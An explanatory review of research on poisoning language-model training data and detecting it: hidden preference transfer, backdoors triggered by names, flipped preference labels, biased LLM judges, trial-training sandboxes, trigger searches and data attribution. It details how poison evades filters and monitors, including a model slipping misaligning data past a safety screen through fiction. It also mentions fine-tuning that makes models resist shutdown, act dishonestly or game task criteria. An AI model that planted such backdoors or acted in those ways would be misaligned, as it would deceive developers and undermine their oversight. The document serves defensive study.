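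The LLM judge had a different disadvantage. It was based on GPT-5.1-mini, which the researchers had already used to remove suspicious examples from the datasets, so it was searching text that the same model had already passed. This made the test difficult but not unrealistic, because real attackers can also check their files against public filters.

All the answers were short, which helped hide the preference. Longer answers might reveal it more clearly, and many developers would not want such terse training data anyway. The researchers also did not formally test human reviewers.

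Some hints of the target probably remained in the Phantom Transfer text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* criticizes an early version of the work for this, and the bin liners are an example. The paraphrase study controlled meaning more strictly than Phantom Transfer but used only one model, while Phantom Transfer used many. Neither study shows that prose with no trace of a preference in its meaning can pass that preference between unrelated models.

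Filters can also fail when poison is a small minority. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. The researchers tried an LLM judge and several configurations of three anomaly detectors, and most configurations found no poison. That attack was meant to extract private training data rather than instill an opinion, so the comparison with Phantom Transfer is indirect.

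Mixing a suspect file with plenty of clean data weakened the Phantom Transfer preference, but Clarke and colleagues found cases in which it had the opposite effect. A teacher model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 number sequences for users with a certain name. None of the sequences contained any German, and a student trained only on them never answered in German. A second student, trained on the same sequences plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, answered in German to 72% of prompts that included the name and to none of the others.

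A simplified version of their explanation treats the student's tendency to show the trait as a sum:

tendency = a × task + b × cue

Here "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for numbers, "cue" is 1 if the prompt includes the name, and each is 0 otherwise. Both are always 1 in the poisoned examples, so they determine only a + b, and the model tends to learn to associate the trait with the task. The clean examples have the task but neither the cue nor the trait, which pushes a toward zero. Then only b can account for the poisoned examples, so the name alone becomes enough to activate the trait.

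In this experiment, as in other work with number sequences, the teacher and student were the same model. But Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with the old bird names, which no teacher model wrote. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 600 of these examples, all with one user name, it adopted the 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to that user. When they added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other user names, the figure rose to about 72%.

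The poison must have a cue that the clean data lacks, which probably explains the contrast with Phantom Transfer's plain preference. A dataset hub therefore could not prove an uploaded file safe even by training a model on it and finding no effect, because the same file could create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with other data.

### Training data that passed a safety screen

A preference for a country or an animal is a mild effect, chosen because it is easy to measure. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues tested a more serious effect at Anthropic and reported the results in October 2026 in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They had a Claude model try to misalign a small research model through its training data. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those that Anthropic uses to screen its own training data, and Claude could practice against the monitor. Given enough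 attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behavior into fiction and role-play.

Unlike the bird names or the number sequences, this data did contain unwanted behavior, but in a setting where people accept it. Novels contain liars and murderers, and a screen that rejected every passage about them would reject much good fiction. A monitor has to judge whether a model will learn to write about such characters or to behave like them, and the passage alone may not be enough to tell.

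Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe the test as deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker would not normally have unlimited practice against a company's private monitor, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defenses. The experiment also produced examples that developers can use to test and improve later monitors, much as makers of package scanners use confirmed malware.

### Looking for what an attack cannot give up

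Many filters look for a feature that poison often has, such as an odd word. An attacker can drop that feature if the attack works without it. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) looks for properties that an attack needs. A small group of poisoned examples can change a model only if their effects on training add up, so the pattern they share must occur often enough, and the examples that carry it must push the model in a common direction. If an attacker weakens these properties to avoid detection, the attack should also become weaker.

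TraceGuard works on pictures paired with text, such as captions or answers to questions about the picture. It uses existing models to measure how similar two pictures or two texts are, so the developer doesn't have to train anything on the suspect data. One of its six measurements is:

S(i) = (1/k) × Σ similarity(text i, text j)

The sum covers the k examples whose pictures are most similar to picture i, and k is 10 in the experiments. If a caption about a dog accompanies a picture of a cat, the most similar pictures will mostly have captions about cats, and S will be low. Other measurements count how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, or check whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit better with the texts of similar pictures. TraceGuard ranks all the examples by each of these measurements and looks for those near the top of several rankings. It then determines how many to remove, which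 doesn't require knowing how much poison the data contains.

In tests of 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations. But in one attack, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as without filtering.

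Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked. In one case, the attacker reduced detection to 1%, but the attack's success rate before filtering also fell from 87.4% to 8.1%, as the theory predicts. In another, detection fell to 12.7% and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering, compared with 1.6% when the attacker did not try to evade TraceGuard. Evading detection can therefore weaken an attack, but this trade-off does not protect against every attack.

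Scarce poison was a bigger problem for TraceGuard. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. Only about 0.5% of the examples in the imaginary file of 52,000 were poisoned. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the examples from datasets with no poison, and 20% from a clean mixture of several sources. Li and colleagues warn that removing an example does not prove its contributor meant harm.

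TraceGuard was not tested on text-only instruction data. Five of its six measurements compare pictures with text, and a file of questions and answers has no pictures. A similar filter could perhaps compare prompts with answers, but it is unclear what it would measure, because the answers in the United Kingdom dataset suit their prompts and nobody has identified a phrase or mismatch that carries the preference.

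## Can biased preference labels be told from honest disagreement?

An attacker who poisons preference pairs may not need to write any text. Both answers to a prompt can come from honest sources, and the attacker only has to switch which one is labeled as better. A filter that scans the answers would then find no tampering, because the only change is to the label, which is a single bit.

### From a label to a model's behavior

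Developers call the separate model that learns from preference labels a reward model. As Rando and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, it gives each answer a score that approximates human preferences. Its training usually assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

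r_A and r_B are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as likely as possible, so a label in favor of A pushes r_A up and r_B down, and flipping that label pushes r_A down and r_B up. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model's high-scoring answers more likely.

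Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) attributes DPO's popularity to its efficiency and simplicity.

Training needs no preference labels when a fixed rule can score the answers, as in arithmetic. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker then has no outside labels to corrupt. But no rule can decide which of two condolence letters is kinder, so developers still need people or other models to judge such answers.

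### Why a single label is weak evidence

Honest raters often disagree. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports more agreement about which answer is less harmful than about which is more helpful. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) and *UltraFeedback* (2023), raters could declare a tie, so random guessing would produce about 33% agreement instead of 50%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of preference-labeled conversations, and compared their choices with the existing labels.

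| Study | Whose judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Student raters | 86% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Student raters | 70% |
| *Peering Through Preferences* | One rater and the majority of three others | 62.7% |
| *UltraFeedback* | GPT-4 and human raters | 59.7% |
| Wu | New raters and the labels in HH-RLHF | 56.1% |

Most disagreement between raters is not error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several raters per pair of answers and found conflicting preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. A rater who prefers the short answer isn't wrong, and a saboteur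 who marked it as better would leave the same label.

Asking raters again does not reliably show whether a label was biased or honest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. Wu tested whether raters recognize their own choices by sometimes showing them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, then asking them to justify the choice. Raters missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One rater praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

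### Searching for 100 flipped labels

A defender can learn more by comparing many labels with the choices of a trusted reference rater. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and the reference rater honestly disagrees with 30% of the labels. That rate is realistic. Djuhera and colleagues checked four open preference datasets with a reward model, and its choices matched 70% to 80% of the labels.

Now an attacker flips 100 labels at random. About 70 of them used to match the reference rater's choice and now conflict with it, but the other 30 used to conflict and now match. The total therefore rises by only 40, from 3,000 disagreements to about 3,040. In general, m random flips add

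m × (1 − 2d)

disagreements, where d is the honest disagreement rate. If honest raters disagreed half the time, flipped labels would not change the expected total at all. Chance also makes the total vary, with a standard deviation of

√(n × d × (1 − d))

for n pairs, if each disagreement is independent of the others. Here that is about 46, so an increase of 40 is unremarkable.

If the defender flagged every disagreement, they would catch about 70 of the flipped labels, but only 2.3% of the 3,040 flags would be correct. Deleting the flagged pairs unread would remove almost a third of the dataset and still leave 30 flipped labels. It would also remove every opinion that differs from the reference rater's, so the developer could have just used that rater's labels from the start.

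The search works much better if the attacker had a narrow purpose. Suppose all 100 flips fall in a group of 200 pairs about one company. Honest disagreement alone would produce about 60 conflicts in this group, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The flips raise the number to about 100, which is far too many to be chance. About 70 of those conflicts are flipped labels, so they are well worth checking.

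| Pairs examined | Honest disagreement rate | Flips among them | Disagreements without flips | Disagreements with flips | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 30% | 100 | 3,000 | 3,040 | 46 |
| All 10,000, with closer agreement | 14% | 100 | 1,400 | 1,472 | 35 |
| The 200 about the company | 30% | 100 | 60 | 100 | 6.5 |
| 200 of similar prompt length | 30% | 2 | 60 | 60.8 | 6.5 |

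The second row uses the disagreement rate for harmlessness in *RMB*. Even there, the increase is only about two standard deviations.

The last row shows why the defender has to know which group to test. Sorting the same 10,000 pairs into 50 groups by prompt length spreads the flips too thinly for any group to stand out. Testing many kinds of groups helps only if one of them comes close to the attacker's target, and trying to catch a weaker attack this way produces false alarms. With 30 flips among the pairs about the company, the count would rise to 72, which about two in every 50 clean groups would reach by chance.

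A large excess also doesn't prove sabotage, because the people who labeled the pairs about the company might be its unhappy customers. The defender could check this only with a record of who labeled what.

### The first attacks on human feedback

Researchers have known since 2023 that poisoned preferences can change a model. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest rater who planted a backdoor. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, accuracy held up even at 10% poison. Changing the language model itself took more poison, about 5%, or 3% when the backdoor covered a single topic. Rando and Tramèr suspect that training on feedback resists small amounts of poison because it already has to work despite honest disagreement.

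Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model speak well or badly of particular companies and groups. They added poisoned pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the original data and succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target and attitude. The reward models' accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72%. The researchers considered detection ineffective because the poisoned answers closely resembled the originals. They recommended taking the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data from separate sources, since a clean reward model rarely chose the poisoned answers unless the language model was already writing them most of the time.

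Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models in *PoisonBench* and found that larger ones were not reliably safer. In one set of tests with 3% poison, the trigger raised mentions of the attacker's chosen subject by less than one percentage point in some models and by as much as about 82 in others. They also found a log-linear relationship between the share of poison and its effect, and warned that even a small share could matter.

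Fu and colleagues mainly used DPO, which trains the language model directly on the labels. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack on DPO that needed only 0.5% poison, a tenth of what Rando and Tramèr needed when attacking through a reward model, though the experiments also differed in other ways. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a weaker effect. Models trained with DPO on 10% poisoned pairs learned the attacker's preference but only partly showed it in answers to new prompts. Training still improved their benchmark scores, so a developer would have had a reason to keep the data.

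Many of these attacks changed prompts or answers as well as labels, which gives a text filter something to examine.

### Detectors since 2025

Developers usually test a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it picks the preferred answer in new pairs, but accuracy is a poor way to notice bad labels. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels at random and retrained the model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for a larger one. Statistical tests could detect even the 10% rate, but to use them a defender would need to train several models or have data known to be clean.

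Wu also recalls a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that involved no attacker. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset was released.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for biased labels by their effect on the reward model. An influence function estimates how the model's error on a separate validation set would change if one training example counted slightly more:

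influence of pair i = −g_val · H⁻¹ · g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the error on pair i, which describes how that error changes with the weights. g_val is the same gradient for the validation set, and H describes the curvature of the training error around the current weights. A positive result means the pair makes the model worse on the validation set, so its label is suspect.

Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favor longer answers and, in another test, 4.17% to favor flattery. Influence functions identified these labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did. But each search needed its own validation set. The search for length bias used 2,629 pairs whose preferred answers were concise, and the search for flattery used 171 pairs whose preferred answers were free of it. The defender therefore had to suspect a particular bias beforehand, as in the example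 of the 200 pairs. When Min and colleagues applied the method to the original HH-RLHF labels, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong, so ordinary datasets evidently contain many bad labels that no attacker put there.

A defender who has no specific bias in mind could start with the method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which finds the features that raters favor in preference data without anyone having to name them in advance. Across seven datasets, the method identified a small number of features that people can interpret. These could suggest groups to test, but the defender would still have to decide whether a preference for informal answers, for example, came from the raters or from an attacker.

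Other methods look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested one such method on simulated data. The method found 70% of the flipped labels when all but the closest comparisons could be flipped, and 98% when only very clear ones could, while false flags fell from 1.2% to 0.5%. These results depended on tuning the method with clean data, which a defender may not have. Errors on close comparisons, where this kind of detection is weakest, may also do the most harm. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal if the flips fell on the closest pairs, but kept most of it if they fell on the clearest.

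Deliberate poison can be harder to find than random errors. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested statistical detectors on poisoned preference pairs for models that generate images. One detector, which measured how unusual each preferred image was, caught 23.8% of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 100 poisoned ones, it would correctly flag about 24 pairs and wrongly flag about 495.

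### A preference carried by labels

Earlier experiments on subliminal learning trained students on text that a teacher model had written. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether another model's choices are enough. Their student, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no stated preference and wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a separate copy of the same model. For each sequence, the researchers calculated how much more probable it became for the judge after an instruction to love a certain animal:

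Δs = log P(sequence, with the instruction) − log P(sequence, without it)

The sequence with the highest Δs became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest the rejected answer. The judge wrote none of the text that the student trained on, but it did determine which two of the five sequences entered the dataset, which conveys more than one bit. However, the researchers also trained a second student on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so any difference between the two students must come from the labels.

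The table shows how many points DPO moved each student's preference for the animal in multiple-choice questions, relative to a control student with a neutral judge.

| Animal | Judge's labels | Reversed labels | Gap between the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

The labels clearly had an effect for cats and lions but hardly any for pandas. The gap is larger than the effect of one biased judge, because it adds together movements in opposite directions. For cats, the labels added 5.47 points, slightly less than the 6.52 points from training on sequences that a cat-loving model wrote. For lions, the labels worked better than such sequences, which added only 1.40 points. Magistrali and colleagues emphasize that repeating the process can increase the effect. It did with ordinary fine-tuning, where the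 gaps were small, but a second round of DPO reduced the gap for all three animals.

The researchers used the judge's internal probabilities in these tests, whereas most LLM judges state a choice in writing. When a neutral model instructed to love the animal chose between two sequences in writing, the preference did not transfer. The student trained on the judge's labels gave the animal a higher probability than the student trained on reversed labels on only 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Successful transfer would have produced figures well above 50%. A judge with the preference trained into its weights, plus the instruction, reached 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. The evidence for transfer through written choices is therefore mixed at best, and all of it comes from judges and students built on the same model.

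No reviewer could call the labels in the main experiment wrong, because neither list of numbers is better than the other. A defender with the same judge model could recompute Δs and would find that it matched every label, but would first have to guess both the model and the animal.

### A judge that prefers larger numbers

In October 2026, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, identified what such a hidden signal can consist of. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge gives each one a score rᵢ. The training program converts the scores to

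Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores)

and makes answers with a high Aᵢ more likely. The student never sees text from the judge. The scores also arise during training, so there is no finished set of labels to scan beforehand.

The students were small, with about 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. They wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge built on the same model scored each list by how probable it was under a preference for one animal. Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin whose judge preferred a different animal. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair. Two combinations failed a preliminary check, and 17 showed a transferred preference at a 5% false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

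With invented words, judges favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, judges consistently favored larger or smaller ones depending on their animal, but the direction had nothing to do with the real animal's size. This preference came mostly from the animal's name appearing in the judge's instructions, since it largely persisted when the judge was told to hate the animal instead of love it.

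Kim and Choi then tested whether the difference between the judges caused the transfer. In two combinations, they trained both twins on the average of the two judges' scores. Overall, the students' behavior changed as much as before, but the animal preference no longer transferred.

The effects were small. A transfer score of 0.035, higher than in most of the successful combinations, means that the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the twins. The researchers sampled students' answers in twelve combinations. The animals named shifted in only two of them, and neither shift was significant after correction for the number of tests. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from a different model family, or in 16 tests with larger judges. Those judges had leanings too, but they favored different lists, which did not push the student in the same direction.

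The same process can transfer less harmless traits. When judges were told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, a preference transferred at some point during training in seven of twelve combinations, though not always toward the judge's trait. When students' implied choices did move toward that trait, the shift was at most one percentage point.

A defender who knew about this channel could easily measure the size of the numbers and check whether a judge's scores rise with it. But a judge may favor larger numbers for reasons unrelated to any animal. The part of the scores that depended on the animal made up only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect, so a test of a judge's average behavior would probably miss it. Kim and Choi could isolate it because they had set the judges' preferences themselves.

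One proposal is to test a judge before training begins. The judge scores the same set of the student's answers twice, once when instructed to hold a certain disposition and once when instructed to hold the opposite one. The developer then calculates whether the difference between the scores would push the student toward the disposition. For rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, these measurements predicted which combinations would show no transfer and the direction in which the others would first move. The test can reveal only dispositions that the developer thinks to name in the instructions.

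## Can a dataset be tested in a sandbox, as a package can?

A developer who reads a dataset and finds nothing wrong can still test it by trial training, the closest equivalent to a package sandbox. The developer trains a spare copy of a model on the dataset and then examines that copy.

### Running a package and training on a file

The two tests have similar steps, but the tester of a dataset has much less to observe.

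| Step | Package | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | Isolated container | Spare copy of a model |
| Run | Install the package and call its functions | Fine-tune the model on the file |
| Record | Files opened, programs started, addresses contacted | Answers to prompts the tester has chosen |
| Warning sign | Reading private keys, contacting an unknown server | A change in the answers that the tester considers harmful |

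Code that steals passwords has to open files and contact a server. A sandbox records both, so the tester does not have to guess what the attacker wants. A language model trained on the dataset only produces text in reply to a prompt, so the tester has to choose the prompts, perhaps without knowing the trigger or the unwanted behavior.

Malicious code in a package can also go undetected in a sandbox, for example if it runs only after a certain date, but an analyst can read that condition in the code. In a model, the equivalent condition exists only as a pattern across billions of weights, which nobody can reliably read.

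### Thousands of trial runs

Trial training works on a large scale when the tester knows what to look for. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues used it to collect ordinary-looking datasets that change a model in unexpected ways. This can happen without an attacker. The paper cites a dataset of business skills that turned out to make Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when Anthropic used it in training.

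An automated search produced 9,119 candidate datasets, most with about 150 prompts and answers. Each was aimed at one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the 19th century. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset and gave it 75 to 96 prompts related to the behavior. An LLM judge scored the answers against a written description. A dataset passed if the trained model's rate of the behavior was above the 95% confidence interval for the original model's rate. In all, 6,575 passed, though many effects were modest.

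Trial training at this size takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned five other models on every dataset that passed, which took nearly 33,000 more training runs.

A dataset hub would not know which behavior to test for, so it would have to test for many. If a harmless dataset had a 2.5% chance of failing each test by luck, about 18% of harmless datasets would fail at least one of eight independent tests, and 92% would fail at least one of 100.

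Training can also cause real changes that nobody intended. Of 64 datasets that Ye and colleagues studied more closely, 67% made the model more likely to resist shutdown, although only eight came from a search aimed at that behavior. The researchers think fine-tuning made the model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a standard disclaimer or refusal. A tester who treated every such change as evidence of poison would probably reject a lot of ordinary data.

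### When the real training run differs

A developer who downloads a dataset may train a different model from the one used in the trial. Of the 6,575 datasets that had affected Qwen3-1.7B, 72% also had their effect on all five of the other models, which ranged from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The share was only 53% among datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, meaning that three LLM auditors had all failed to pick the intended behavior from a list. Because these figures exclude datasets that had no effect on Qwen3-1.7B, they do not measure how many would pass a trial on a small model and still change a larger one. Some datasets lost their effect even when Ye and colleagues repeated the training on the same model.

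The rest of the training data can matter even more. The German backdoor appeared only after Clarke and colleagues added clean examples. Longer training does not explain this, because Qwen3-8B still gave no German answers when the researchers trained it on the poisoned number lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took.

They also varied the share of poison in a training set of 30,000 examples. The model answered in German to 58.7% of prompts containing the trigger name when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but to none when all of them were. A tester who trained a model only on the suspect file would therefore have chosen the mixture least likely to reveal the problem.

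Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more serious behavior. They poisoned the data with examples of an assistant gaming a task's stated criteria instead of doing the task properly. Each example included an instruction asking for this, because earlier research suggested that including one makes a model less likely to misbehave without it. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before this training. When only 20% of the training examples were poisoned, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the same model did so only 4.5% of the time, so a tester would also have needed the right prompt.

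The choice of clean data made a large difference. The next table shows the results when 20% of the examples were poisoned, with the poison-only result for comparison.

| Clean data in the mixture | Misaligned answers with the instruction |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca-20k (programming) | 8.8% |
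| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 6.0% |

To explain the pattern, Clarke and colleagues propose a formula for the share of the trait that appears when the cue is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the trait with the cue. The constant c is much larger than a because the cue is only a small part of the prompt.

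With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

The formula also leaves out the model and the training settings, both of which affected the results. When Clarke and colleagues trained models on 100,000 poisoned number lists and no clean data, Gemma-3-4b-it answered in German 74% of the time in one run, while Qwen3-8B never exceeded 4%. Gemma learned the backdoor from mixed data with AdamW, a common method for adjusting weights, but not with a simpler method called SGD.

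These experiments used small models and data that the researchers had built for the purpose, and nobody knows how common the effect is in practice. Dilution can also weaken poison, as it did for the preferences in Phantom Transfer. A package's behavior can depend on other packages, but each package lists its dependencies, so a sandbox can install them too. A dataset comes with no list of the data that someone will later combine with it.

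The developer who assembles the final mixture can run a more faithful test by training one model with the suspect file and another without it, using the same settings, and comparing the two. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training, and the developer still has to decide which prompts to test the models with.

### Searching a trained model for a trigger

A tester who suspects a backdoor can try many possible triggers and see whether any activates it. To measure how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, using six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, the models complied with harmful requests, classified harmful requests as safe, or wrote negatively, either in general or about one person. The imagined defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no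 training data, clean model for comparison, or information about the trigger.

A very simple search worked best. It added one candidate string at a time to about 150 prompts, counted how often the unwanted behavior appeared, and ranked the candidates by that count. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The search sometimes failed because the backdoor had never worked well.

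However, Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list themselves, along with about 24,000 random tokens. Their test therefore shows that a defender can often recognize a trigger after trying it, but not that the defender would think to try it. A defender can solve this for single-token triggers by testing the model's whole vocabulary. Longer triggers are much harder to find, because even 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would require more than 86 billion answers.

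Three other methods used the model's gradients to build a trigger piece by piece, but never recovered the real one. They produced jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also made some of the rankings meaningless. In one test, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random strings also made Qwen3-4B classify unsafe requests as safe.

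Hughes and colleagues could separate many jailbreaks from triggers by looking inside the model. They measured σ₁, the strength of the interaction between the input and the weights that control a behavior such as refusing. For each candidate, they then calculated

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Real triggers usually reduced σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the effective strings that were not triggers and kept nearly all the real triggers.

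This approach is least useful when the cue is not a fixed string. The backdoor against one person had no added trigger and activated whenever that person was the subject. Hughes and colleagues say it can't be found by a search over tokens or by a defender who doesn't already suspect the target. Another backdoor, trained on several ways of referring to one politician, also responded to the names of two others. Responses to unintended names could help a defender notice that something is wrong, but not identify the exact cue.

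*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed their backdoors. Its description closely resembles that of the larger benchmark, so it is probably an earlier version of the same work, not independent confirmation.

Detection can also depend on how the model was trained. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested detectors that reconstruct a trigger and detectors that learn to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Both kinds did well on standard benchmarks but much worse when the model had been trained on the poison either more or less intensively than usual. Someone who trains a model on a downloaded dataset may choose such settings without intending to hide anything, so a detector's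 benchmark score may not apply to their model.

### Making the model reveal its training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) had better results by getting backdoored models to reproduce parts of their training data. Their method relies on these models' tendency to memorize poisoned examples especially well. The scanner needs only the model's files. It gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, has it generate text from there under 510 different settings, and collects text fragments that recur in the outputs.

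The scanner then tests which fragments behave like triggers. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answer. The model also attends unusually little to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt. The scanner scores each fragment on these three signs, then checks whether any of the ten highest-scoring fragments substantially changes the model's answers.

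The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner was also designed mainly for fixed triggers. Its last step used a different measure for each of the two behaviors, so a defender would need measures that cover whatever behavior the attacker had chosen.

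Someone testing a dataset has the training file, which the defenders in both of these studies lacked. They could take recurring phrases from it and try each one on the trial model, instead of guessing from the whole vocabulary or waiting for the model to output its training data. This seems promising for fixed triggers, although neither study tested it. It would help little with the plain preferences in Phantom Transfer, which need no trigger.

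A different method has worked on a cue based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks groups of prompts by how unusually the suspect model processes them. In one example, the cue was an obsession with Harry Potter, and the method compared 518 groups. In all eight backdoored models tested, the group with the cue ranked far above chance, at least seven standard deviations from the average of the harmless groups. But the tester has to include a group of prompts containing the cue.

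### Tracing a behavior back to the examples

If a trial model misbehaves, the developer will want to know which examples to remove. Data attribution, the nearest equivalent to finding the responsible lines in a package, estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. Influence functions, which Min and colleagues used to find biased preference labels, are one form of data attribution.

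*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) applied influence functions to text classification without using any information about the trigger. Reversing the meaning of a test sentence should also reverse the influence of an honest training example. For example, a favorable review that helps a model recognize praise should have the opposite effect when the test sentence becomes a complaint. A poisoned example may keep the same strong influence in both cases, because the model learned to associate its label with the trigger rather than the meaning.

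Li tested this on 1,000 film-review examples, about 33 of them poisoned. With only one way of changing the test sentences, the method found all the poison, but only 3.5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. This was hardly better than flagging everything, which would have given 3.3%. With six kinds of change combined, one version found 91% of the poison with no false alarms, and another found all of it, with 66% of its flags correct.

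The method still requires test sentences from the task that the attack affects, and their meaning must be easy to reverse, which is true of a sentence of praise but not of a request for a story. The calculation took up to four hours on one graphics processor for 1,000 examples and T5-small, a very small language model. At that rate, a dataset of 52,000 examples would take about 200 hours, and a larger model would take longer.

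Subliminal learning is a harder test because the examples have no visible connection with the trait. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (September 2026) tested three attribution methods on number sequences that passed on a preference for an animal, using three models with three target animals each, in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* Two of the methods compare the direction in which a training example pushes the weights with the direction that would make the model name the animal. The third, EK-FAC, also accounts for how sensitive the model is to changes to its weights in different directions, so it approximates an influence function more closely.

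EK-FAC ranked the examples well for dogs on Qwen2.5-3B. Training on the highest-ranked 30% produced as strong a preference as training on the full dataset, while the lowest-ranked examples produced little or none. The ranking was less effective for elephants. On OLMo-3-7B, dogs were the only case in which any method reliably ranked whole examples. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

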